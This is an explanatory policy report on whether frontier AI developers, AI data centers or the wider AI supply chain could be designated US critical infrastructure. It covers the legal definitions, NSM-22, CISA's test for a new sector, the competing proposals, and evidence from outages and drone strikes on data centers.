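# Designating Frontier AI as Critical Infrastructure in the United States

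## What critical infrastructure means in US law and who can designate it

In US law, critical infrastructure means the systems and assets whose loss would gravely harm the country. The federal government sorts them into 16 sectors, including energy, water and banking. Several groups want it to add frontier AI, meaning either the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, or the wider industry around them. The question is whether this would give the government new powers to protect AI developers.

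Attackers most want these companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's consent or safeguards. Developers also hold unpublished training methods, customers' data and access to large clusters of specialized chips. The government already treats some of this as a security matter. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that President Trump had directed agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries. No designation of AI was in place when he gave that order.

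### Four things that share a name

Arguments about designation often confuse four legally distinct situations, any of which can occur without the others. A system may meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, which is a judgment about how badly the country would suffer without it. A company may belong to a designated sector, meaning an industry on the federal list. The government may list an individual organization as especially important. Finally, an agency may regulate a company, but only if Congress has authorized it to.

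A sector can be designated as critical infrastructure without having binding security rules. Pipelines belonged to a designated sector for years, and Congress had authorized the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to regulate them, but the agency preferred voluntary cooperation. It issued binding orders only after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Congress let the anti-terrorism rules for chemical plants lapse in July 2023, but chemicals remained a designated sector, and the inspectors who had enforced the rules continued to offer voluntary advice.

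Owners and operators identify themselves as part of a sector, and nobody has to admit them. The information technology sector includes software developers and service providers, so a frontier AI developer can plausibly claim to belong to it today. Belonging to a sector does not prove that a company runs anything that meets the statutory definition of critical infrastructure. For example, the draft reporting rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incident reporting, would cover some companies whose systems do not meet that definition.

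### The statutory definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The definition is now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c, and most later laws and directives use it.

The legal definition of critical infrastructure begins with "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so a company or an industry qualifies only through the systems and assets it runs. "Virtual" covers software and data. The presidential memorandum that now governs the field defines an asset broadly enough to include information, a network or a process. On that reading, a file of model weights and the building that houses it are both assets.

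Critical infrastructure consists of systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would cause national harm. Congress set no numerical threshold or test for "vital". President Clinton's 1998 directive was narrower, covering only what was essential to the "minimum operations of the economy and government".

Congress defined critical infrastructure by the effects of its "incapacity or destruction," meaning that it stops working or ceases to exist. That definition covers a blackout more naturally than the theft of a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the developer's own copy keeps running, and the harm comes from how the service uses the stolen copy.

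Finally, the loss must have a "debilitating impact" on "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or on some combination of them. The definition leaves open how much harm counts as debilitating, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has struggled to decide. Its first national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had entered subway stations one by one. In 2007 Congress demanded a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. DHS eventually set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. By May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them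 in the top tier.

Given this history, it is fairly easy to argue that frontier AI meets the definition, but meeting it generally doesn't require any agency to act. The definition does have legal consequences in some cases. For example, federal sentencing guidelines provide for heavier punishment of certain computer crimes that disrupt critical infrastructure, and judges decide case by case whether the victim's systems qualify. If an AI developer were attacked today, a prosecutor could argue that its systems qualify even without a designation.

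### Sectors, lead agencies and CISA

The list of sectors comes from the White House. The current version is in the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which President Biden issued on April 30, 2024. It replaced President Obama's 2013 directive, PPD-21, and kept the same number of sectors. Each sector has a lead agency, officially called its Sector Risk Management Agency, and some have two.

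| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
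| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture and Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

A lead agency is its sector's everyday contact in the federal government. Every two years it assesses the sector's risks and draws up a plan to manage them. It passes threat intelligence to owners and operators and gives or arranges technical help. Biden also told lead agencies to work out minimum security requirements for their sectors and, where they lacked the legal power to impose them, to draft a request to Congress.

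In a 2023 review that the Congressional Research Service cites, officials at lead agencies told Congress's audit office that they had "limited or no dedicated resources" for this work, and that they had trouble seeing what was happening in their sectors because participation was voluntary. Only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts were effective. An AI sector would get a lead agency on the day it was designated, but that agency would still need staff and a budget for the work.

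The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018, coordinates federal work to protect critical infrastructure. Its director holds the title of National Coordinator. CISA combines the sectors' data to assess risks that cross industries, advises on whether the list of sectors should change, and offers technical help directly to owners and operators. It has few powers to compel action, with the main exception being the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It can issue binding security directives to federal agencies but not to companies, and it can subpoena internet providers to find out who operates a vulnerable system.

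NSM-22 itself binds only federal agencies. Biden addressed it to cabinet secretaries and agency heads, and a company that ignored it would break no law. Its closing provisions also rule out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a company in a designated sector that asked for help and got none could not sue under the memorandum. Everything in it also depends on Congress providing the money.

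Designation can still affect companies. Biden told agencies with regulatory powers to use them to set minimum security requirements, departing from the preference for voluntary partnership that dated from the Clinton years (Congressional Research Service, *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, 2024). But that instruction only has force where a regulator already exists. TSA could give orders to pipeline companies because Congress had given it authority over pipelines, and designating AI would not give any agency equivalent authority over AI developers.

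States sometimes give legal force to federal labels that had none. In March 2020, CISA published advisory guidelines on which workers were essential during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some states wrote the guidelines into their closure orders, which made them law in those states. A state legislature could do the same with a federal designation of AI.

### Lists of individual organizations

Designation covers an industry, while listing picks out one organization within it. For a given AI developer, listing might well matter more.

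Biden directed CISA to keep a list of "systemically important entities", meaning organizations that control critical infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could cause cascading harm on a national scale. "Malfunction" is broader than the statute's "incapacity or destruction" and could plausibly cover a widely used model that stays online after someone has tampered with it. CISA compiles the list with lead agencies, which can nominate organizations. Agencies use the list to decide who gets warnings and help first, and regulators may consider it when setting requirements.

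Biden did not prescribe a method for choosing the entities, and the list is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it already includes an AI developer. It could, because NSM-22 does not require a new sector to be created first, and DHS could propose an AI company as a member of the information technology sector.

The list of systemically important entities has a predecessor in section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which Obama issued on the same day as PPD-21. Section 9 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects, but it excluded commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services. Under NSM-22, the newer list also satisfies the section 9 requirement, but Biden's description of that list does not repeat the exclusion.

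It is unclear whether the exception still limits anything, since Biden did not amend the 2013 order. Even if it does, it probably blocks less than it first appears to. A chatbot is a consumer service, and paid access to a model looks like a commercial product, but the weights on a developer's own servers and the cluster where it trains its next model are hard to describe as either.

### Who can create a sector or subsector

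A President can add a sector by issuing a new directive, and Congress can add one by statute, as some members have proposed for space systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security's power to act alone is less clear. NSM-22 makes the Secretary responsible for evaluating the need for changes to the sectors and approving them, but the same sentence also has the Secretary make recommendations to the President. An earlier passage extends those recommendations to subsectors and lead agencies. In 2017, under PPD-21, a Secretary created the subsector for election systems. A Secretary who tried the same for AI could cite that precedent and NSM-22's wording on approving changes, but going through the President would be safer.

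A subsector is also a smaller request than a full sector. Biden defined a sector as a collection of assets, networks or organizations that serve a common function for national security, the economy or public health and safety. A subsector is a part of a sector with resources, interests or functions in common. Frontier AI could therefore become a subsector of information technology and keep DHS as its lead agency, without having to be shown to perform a national function of its own.

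Section 9002 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required DHS to review the list of critical infrastructure sectors and report on it, and then to reevaluate the list at least every five years. The President has 180 days to act on a recommendation. CISA weighs proposed sectors against four criteria of its own.

The first round produced no new sector. DHS sent its report to Congress in November 2021, having considered sectors for space and for the bioeconomy (industries built on biotechnology) without formally recommending either. Biden endorsed the report's recommendations. NSM-22, issued nearly two and a half years after the report, kept the same 16 sectors. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, CISA's page on the change, gives advances in AI as one of the reasons the old directive needed replacing. Officials saw AI as a change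 in the threats facing existing sectors and did not make it a sector.

### Whether NSM-22 is still in force

The presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure appears to still be in force as of December 2026, though the White House has had it under review since the spring of 2025. A President can rescind or rewrite such a memorandum without Congress, so a designation that rests on one is just as easy to reverse, and only a statute would make it durable.

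Trump began the review with *Executive Order 14239* on March 18, 2025. The order gave the National Security Advisor 180 days to examine federal policies on critical infrastructure, including NSM-22, and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. Trump wanted state and local governments to take on more of the work and policy to "move beyond information sharing to action". The order left NSM-22 in place. The deadline passed in September 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents the order called for were still not available.

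One of them, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), was published in June, about a year late. It promises simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors, with clearer roles and fewer "redundant advisory bodies". It would reserve federal effort for events that no state can manage alone or no company can coordinate. The strategy does not mention NSM-22 or propose adding or dropping a sector. Its closest reference to the theft of model weights is a general aim of denying adversaries the know-how behind advanced technologies.

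In the same month, Trump issued new cybersecurity rules for the government's classified, military and intelligence systems. The rules rescinded two earlier directives, one from 1990 and one from 2022, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). NSM-22 was not one of them. Because the rules cover a different subject from NSM-22, this is only weak evidence that the administration announces when it rescinds a directive.

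DHS, meanwhile, still uses the sectors. ANCHOR-CI, its 2026 framework for meetings between government and infrastructure companies, has four types of council, and CyberScoop reported that one type is for the federally designated sectors. CISA will manage the councils and appoint their members. An industry designated now would join a system that is still organized by sector, under an administration that wants to shrink that system.

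## What would be designated: developers, data centers or the whole supply chain

The groups that want the government to designate AI disagree about what the designation should cover. The broadest proposal extends from chip plants to the platforms that deliver models to customers. Another covers only large data centers, and Anthropic once suggested a subsector for frontier developers alone. The boundary determines which companies get federal attention and which kind of attack the government prepares for.

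### What each proposal covers

Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov drew the widest boundary in *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit. Their AI sector would include any organization, facility, technology or industry whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It has four parts: model development, including the weights; data centers and other computing facilities; the design and manufacture of AI chips; and the platforms that serve models to users. Power, water and communications would mostly stay in their own sectors. But infrastructure built specifically for AI computing would join the AI sector, including power plants on the sites of AI data centers and the fiber that links those centers.

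Kelly and Maksimov want the President to create this sector by national security memorandum. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, would then grade AI systems by how advanced they are, their intended uses, the sectors that use them and the harm they could do. The grades would guide the choice of entities for the sector. The published definition is therefore more of an outer limit, and actual membership would depend on an assessment that hasn't happened yet. Agencies would also list the most important AI companies as systemically important entities.

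The report calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency but doesn't name one. In an interview for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), Maksimov named CISA for the role, partly because the agency already coordinates work across federal departments.

In *Securing the Stack* (June 2026), the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, wants Trump to make AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, under CISA, by amending or replacing NSM-22. Only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work would qualify, a threshold taken from Executive Order 14318, Trump's July 2025 order on faster permits for data centers. The group's main concern is "continuity of compute", which means keeping the data centers behind important AI systems running through attacks, blackouts and accidents.

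As an alternative, the American Security Project suggests that Congress pass H.R. 5927, a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to certain AI infrastructure projects. That act lets the President support domestic production and put national security orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Those powers might help a company build a data center sooner, but they are a poor substitute for what the group says is missing, a sector with a lead agency.

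The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on data centers on April 29, 2026. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk, working with industry or leading the response to an attack. According to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* (2026), Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom saw a benefit in data center companies having their own coordinating council. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud providers, because many of the same companies own both. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's center for sharing threat information, said data centers were already part of the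 discussions. His center had set up a special interest group for them.

Accounts of the hearing differ on how strongly the witnesses supported a new sector. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that every witness agreed when Representative Vince Fong asked whether Congress should copy the United Kingdom, which treats data centers as a separate sector. CyberScoop reported that one of the four took no position on a separate designation. Montgomery was more cautious in his written testimony than in his spoken suggestion. Montgomery (2026) asked Congress to designate space systems. He wrote that data centers and cloud services fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, and asked only that CISA explain where they fit. The witnesses showed interest in data centers but had not settled on a plan, and the options they discussed were not aimed at companies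 that train models.

The narrowest proposal came from a developer, Anthropic. Its July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*, called for treating the advanced AI sector as "something akin to" critical infrastructure in how closely government and companies cooperate on security. It mentioned a special subsector of information technology only as an example of how to do this.

These boundaries suit different threats. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes between protecting particular assets and keeping a function going. The second approach tries to make any single asset less important, for instance by building in spares. The American Security Project takes this approach when it calls for duplicate data centers in different regions, which is sensible protection against outages. But each extra site that runs a model needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal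 them from. A data center sector run for continuity could therefore reduce outages without making the weights any safer.

### Four legal forms

A new sector would give AI the most formal structure, with a lead agency, its own plan and normally a council for dealing with the government. Either the President or Congress could create the sector, but in practice agencies first have to agree on who will lead it. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, told CyberScoop that this had made it very difficult to get a space sector approved. The last review took more than two years to reach a presidential decision and added no sector.

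The American Security Project also expects more from a new sector than the law provides. It says lead agencies have authority under NSM-22 to set minimum security requirements, but only Congress can grant that authority. Existing sectors vary widely in how well they work. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's risk management center, told CyberScoop that the current 16 are "all over the place".

A subsector of information technology would keep DHS as the lead agency and avoid most of the argument over who leads. The President could create it, and perhaps the Secretary of Homeland Security could do so alone, as the Secretary did for election systems. With a willing Secretary, this could plausibly take months rather than years. Frontier developers would probably get their own council, but they would share a lead agency with the rest of the technology industry. A subsector would suit Anthropic's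 boundary and perhaps one drawn around data centers, but not Kelly and Maksimov's, because theirs includes power plants, which are hard to describe as part of information technology.

The government could instead confirm that developers already belong to the information technology sector. Developers can join the sector's industry bodies now without a government decision, as data center companies have done at the sharing center. CISA could say explicitly in the sector's plan that the sector includes developers, much as Montgomery wants it to do for data centers. That may be slow, since the communications sector's latest public plan dates from 2015, and Montgomery could not find online the new version that CISA gave Congress's audit office in September 2025. Recognition would give developers access to existing meetings and threat reports, but it would not make any particular official responsible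 for protecting model weights.

CISA lists companies one at a time and needs no new law or directive to do so. It decides in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long a decision takes. According to PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It*, CISA had begun mapping such companies under its former director Jen Easterly while Congress was still considering whether to require it. A listed company gets priority for warnings and help, but its suppliers and competitors do not.

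CyberScoop also reported that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Adding a company to a sector would not put it on the list of systemically important entities.

CISA itself seems to be moving toward an approach closer to listing. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that acting director Nick Andersen said the agency is starting to move away from classifying infrastructure by broad sector and toward the "crown jewels" that adversaries are most likely to target. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency has also been seeking generalists. If an AI sector were created now, CISA would lead it while putting less weight on sectors.

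Frontier AI suits listing fairly well because only a few companies train the most capable models. Listing those companies and using the sector they can already join is probably the quickest way to protect them. But this would not give them a public federal commitment or their own council, and a later administration could drop them from the list without disclosing it.

### Five cases at the boundary

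The table shows whether each of four possible boundaries would cover five kinds of company. The answers are interpretations of each proposal's wording, because the proposals' backers have not addressed these cases. The third boundary is Montgomery's combined sector, and the fourth is the subsector that Anthropic suggested.

| Case | Americans for Responsible Innovation | American Security Project | Data centers and cloud | Frontier developers |
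|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that rents all its computing | Yes | No, but the large sites it rents are | No, but its cloud provider is | Yes |
| Cloud company that also trains models | Yes, at least its AI operations | Its large AI data centers only | Yes, though perhaps not its model developers | Its model developers only |
| Developer that publishes its weights | Yes | Only its large data centers, if it has any | Only its data centers, if it has any | Yes, if its models are advanced enough |
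| Chip plant | Yes, if it mainly makes AI chips | No | No | No |
| Small firm that adapts another's model | Yes, unless the later assessment excludes it | No | No | No |

A developer that rents its computing is the hardest case for the data center proposals. The sector would cover the data center's owner, who can guard the building and the servers. But a thief who steals a password from one of the developer's employees, or bribes the employee, gets in through the developer's accounts. CISA's regular contacts would be at the owner rather than the developer. To protect model weights, a data center sector would have to cover tenants as well as owners.

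Kelly and Maksimov's "primary purpose" test has a weakness when applied to a whole cloud company. Google, for example, is plainly a frontier AI developer, but it would arguably fail the test because it earns most of its revenue from advertising. The test works better if agencies apply it to individual facilities and divisions, which its wording allows. Even then, a data center that runs both AI models and ordinary websites may have no clear primary purpose, or one that changes as customers come and go.

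A developer that publishes its model weights does not need federal help to protect those weights from theft, but there is still a case for covering it. It may have unreleased models and unpublished training methods that could be stolen. Federal help could also be useful against sabotage, because an attacker who tampered with a model before its release could reach everyone who built on it, and the developer could not recall the copies.

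Only Kelly and Maksimov would include chip plants. A contract manufacturer may make AI processors and phone chips in the same plant, in which case its primary purpose depends on its mix of orders. As a hardware maker, it arguably already belongs to the information technology sector. Kelly and Maksimov also worry about sabotage of the chip plants concentrated in East Asia, but a US sector would not directly cover those plants. At best, a lead agency could help American buyers prepare for a shortage.

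The proposal's definition would include a small firm that adapts another company's model for dentists, because AI is all the firm does and the definition sets no minimum size. It would exclude a hospital chain that uses AI for far more serious decisions, because the chain's primary purpose is medicine, though the chain would remain in the healthcare sector. CISA and NIST might well drop the small firm when they graded AI systems. In practice, the AI sector's boundary would then depend on the agencies' grading criteria, which the proposal only outlines.

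### The cost of drawing the line too widely or too narrowly

The best argument for a broad boundary is that attackers can get in through suppliers. Matt Wyckhouse, founder of the security company Finite State, told ClearanceJobs that a serious compromise of a data center may begin with a vulnerable component, altered firmware or an insecure update. The American Security Project makes a similar point about cooling controllers and power equipment, which come from a few vendors with opaque supply chains, but its proposed sector would leave those vendors out.

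But a broad boundary could put a power plant on the site of an AI data center in both the energy sector and the AI sector, with two lead agencies asking it for information. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University argues that under current policy "nearly anything and everything is or can be classified as critical infrastructure". The government's first asset database included petting zoos, which suggests that the worry is reasonable. In a sector with thousands of AI application companies, a developer with weights worth stealing would also have to be listed to stand out. CISA would have to serve all those companies while short of staff. Montgomery, citing the agency's own assessment, put CISA's vacancy rate at 40 percent in key mission areas.

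A narrow designation can leave out the assets it is meant to protect. A threshold in megawatts covers large data centers, but a model's weights are just as valuable when stored in a small one. A developer could train a model in a designated data center and then run it from several sites below the threshold, each with its own copy of the weights. Because the order counts only new electrical load, the threshold could also exclude an older data center converted to AI work.

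A subsector for frontier developers avoids the problem of building size, but someone has to define "frontier" and keep the definition current as models improve. The government would also have to decide when to remove a company that has fallen behind. If outages are the main worry, this boundary is too narrow, because a failure at a cloud provider, which might not be in the subsector, could take several developers' models offline at once.

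To protect model weights from theft, a better designation would cover the developer and any facility that stores or runs its most capable models, regardless of who owns the building or how much power it uses. None of the proposals does this. Kelly and Maksimov's comes closest, but it also covers chip making and many small firms. The statute would allow the narrower designation because it refers to systems and assets rather than companies.

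## Whether frontier AI meets the test for designation

The Department of Homeland Security (2021) published CISA's test for a new sector in an appendix to its review of the sector list. Officials must answer yes to five questions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses into four criteria. The industry must form a coherent sector, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must be inadequate to manage its risks, and coordination with the government must help. CISA set no thresholds and called the decision partly qualitative, so two officials could disagree on the same facts.

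Frontier AI can probably meet the criteria on coherence and unmanaged risk, but proving that a disruption would be debilitating is much harder. Theft of model weights, the main fear about frontier developers, barely counts as a disruption.

### A coherent sector

CISA asks whether the proposed sector is a "logical collection of assets, systems, or networks" that provides a common function to the economy, government or society. Frontier developers fit this description fairly well. They train general-purpose models on large clusters of chips, sell access to similar customers and have the same kind of asset to guard. They may also share weaknesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a NIST warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organizations use the same model or algorithm and are therefore more likely to fail together.

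But these companies can already claim to belong to the information technology sector, and CISA has another way of tracking what they do. In 2019 it published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, such as supplying or distributing something the country needs. CISA officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they wanted to see how failures spread across the 16 sectors. A model used by banks, utilities and hospitals is a good candidate for that kind of analysis, which CISA could do without creating a new sector.

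Overlap alone shouldn't disqualify AI, since existing sectors overlap too, and a list of functions doesn't give developers a lead agency. But an AI sector becomes less coherent as its boundary widens. A company that trains models and a company that makes chips belong to one supply chain, but it is hard to argue that they perform a common function. A sector limited to frontier developers would meet this criterion more easily than the four-part sector that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

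They do worse on the next criterion, because the best-documented damage so far comes from failures at cloud data centers.

### How much the country depends on a few models

CISA asks whether disruptions "could" lead to debilitating impacts, but the statute is stricter and covers only systems whose incapacity or destruction "would" have such an impact. Officials have applied the definition loosely and could easily find that AI meets it, but the evidence that it does is weaker than advocates of designation suggest.

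People clearly use AI a great deal. The American Security Project says that more than 90 percent of federal workers use AI or plan to. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week, and a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools daily. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that AI writes about 30 percent of the company's code, though Microsoft sells AI coding tools and has a reason to give a high figure.

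The military examples are stronger. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, US forces used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in operations in Iran. Palantir's Maven Smart System uses AI to support command decisions, and in 2026 the Pentagon made it a program of record, which gives it an established place in defense planning.

Most of these figures measure use rather than dependence. A programmer who uses an AI tool every day can still write code without it, only more slowly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the risk assessments that lead agencies had written for all 16 sectors and one subsector. Every assessment identified uses of AI, but none measured the level of risk by combining how likely a failure was with how much harm it would do. The agencies had only 90 days for the work, which may explain the omission. Even so, at the end of 2024 the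 government knew that every sector used AI but had not worked out what would happen if those sectors lost it.

### AI inside infrastructure and AI as infrastructure

Much of the evidence for dependence concerns infrastructure companies' use of AI, which doesn't establish that AI developers are themselves infrastructure. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and grid operators have long used machine learning to analyze data from sensors and power plants. A utility's own fault-detection model, running on its own servers, would keep working if OpenAI went offline. If that model is unsafe, the energy sector already has a lead agency that can help.

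*Load-Bearing* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, is mainly about this use of AI inside infrastructure. It contrasts the failure of a model at a bank, which might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off the power. The harm depends on the job the AI is doing, so a powerful model doing a minor job may matter less than a simple one that controls a pump.

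The Energy Department's recent work uses AI in a way that can tolerate an outage. According to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. If that tool stopped for a day, the analysis would be late, but the power would stay on.

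AI becomes infrastructure in its own right when many essential services rely on a model that an outside developer runs, and cannot do without it or quickly replace it. Pendleton and colleagues think AI will gradually displace human labor, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. If so, this kind of dependence is likely to become more common. For example, if a utility replaced its control-room staff with an agent running on a developer's model, an outage at the developer would disrupt the utility's operations too.

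AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore shut down a model that a utility needs to restore power.

The Carnegie paper calls for safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive, and notes that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. This is a good argument for planning early but a weaker one for designation, because the statutory test is what losing a system would do today. A forecast of future dependence does not show that the country already depends on frontier models enough to meet that test.

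### What outages and attacks have done

The best natural experiment so far came on September 3, 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all went down on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but simultaneous outages of all three are unusual.

Anthropic's errors began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific Time, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and ended by 9:16, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. OpenAI's problems started at 7:43 with a routing error, which the company fixed in about half an hour, but a second period of errors followed. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge any.

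CircleID and Xinhua both describe lost access to chatbots, coding tools and the connections other companies' software uses, and neither mentions harm to an essential public service. That is mild evidence against a debilitating impact, but it comes from one outage that lasted hours. An outage of several weeks might be much worse, and customers will probably rely on these models more heavily in a year than they did in September.

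*Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) describes a run of technology failures in November that grounded flights, slowed banking and took down Microsoft Outlook around the world. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the cause matters less than the outcome, and that people care about things like clean drinking water and groceries on the shelves. By that standard, the grounding of flights was more serious than the loss of three chatbots.

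The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers affected essential services. On March 1, 2026, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage.

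Customers felt the effects quickly. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* lists outages at the ride-hailing service Careem and two payment apps, and disruption at financial institutions including Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank.

The strikes were only partly an attack on AI infrastructure, although Americans for Responsible Innovation presents them as one. The services that failed included Amazon's general computing, storage and databases, and a payment app that loses its database stops working whether or not it uses AI. The strikes are strong evidence that large data centers are vital and that a military enemy will target them, but much weaker evidence about frontier developers. The closest link to those developers is that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, as *Iran struck AWS facilities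 in Bahrain and the UAE* reports, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

### How quickly users could switch

The harm from losing one model depends largely on how fast its users can move to another. A chatbot user can open a rival's website in a minute. On September 3, Claude users would have been able to switch to ChatGPT for part of the morning, because ChatGPT's problems started about 80 minutes after Claude's and OpenAI fixed its routing error while Claude was still failing.

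A company that has built a model into its own software needs longer to switch, because it has to connect to the new model, adjust its instructions and test the results. A company that has prepared a second supplier might switch automatically, while one that hasn't could plausibly need days or weeks. Classified military systems are probably the slowest, because a replacement model needs security approval before anyone can use it on secret data.

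Switching also requires spare capacity. If a leading developer's models went offline for a month, its rivals would need enough chips to serve its customers as well as their own. Competing models may also run in the same data centers. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, traced an outage that morning to its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has established a common cause for the three companies' failures, but CircleID points out that simultaneous but separate failures can hurt customers as much as a shared one.

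A debilitating impact therefore seems most likely in a long outage that affects several developers at once, or in military work where a replacement would take too long. No such outage has happened, and outsiders can't check the military case because the details are classified. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky argues that the potential consequences of failure in digital infrastructure are poorly understood and calls for stress tests of the systems that AI runs on. Tests that cut off a model to see which services stop would provide better evidence than another survey of how many people use AI.

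On the public record, frontier AI plausibly meets CISA's "could" but has not clearly met the statute's "would".

### Whether existing arrangements manage the risk

The case for designation is easier to make on this point, because CISA asks only whether existing arrangements leave some risks "not fully addressed". Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI faces threats with no parallel in other sectors, including theft of weights, corrupted training data and the spread of one model's flaws to everything built on it. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their own secrets, but no single company is responsible for the risks its customers and competitors share.

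Federal guidance has a similar gap. In 2023, CISA gave lead agencies three categories of AI risk to assess: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure, and failures in the design of those systems. All three are about harm to existing sectors, so an agency could have assessed them all without considering how a developer protects its model weights. Trump has since revoked the executive order that required the assessments.

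One objection to designation is that the government is already acting without it. Trump has told agencies to guard frontier models, and in April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy directed agencies to work with companies against distillation, in which a rival queries a model many times and trains a copy on the answers. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that Commerce and Treasury already have significant roles in AI policy, which would make it harder to choose a lead agency. Officials gave a similar reason for not creating a space sector, saying that space systems were already part of many other sectors.

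These efforts reduce the gap but don't close it. Several agencies can also be involved without any of them being in charge, which is the problem a lead agency is meant to solve. AI probably meets this criterion, but that doesn't show that creating a new sector would improve how the risks are managed, since a lead agency gets no new power to regulate.

### Whether coordination would help

The four-part summary from Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this part of the test look easier than it is. The group asks whether the industry would benefit from the coordination that designation offers, but CISA asks whether companies and agencies need a partnership "beyond any existing collaboration mechanisms". An industry could benefit from more coordination and still fail CISA's test if existing mechanisms could provide it.

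The best reason to think frontier AI needs more support is that some defenses are too expensive or specialized for one company. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that data centers and hardware able to resist the most sophisticated attackers would require research that is still underdeveloped. Developers could share the cost of that research, and the government could tell them which attacks foreign intelligence services are using.

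The record of past partnerships is not very encouraging. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service noted that CISA and its predecessors could not provide reliable data on whether their programs led companies to invest efficiently in national resilience. The success of partnerships still often depends on whether companies are willing and able to take part.

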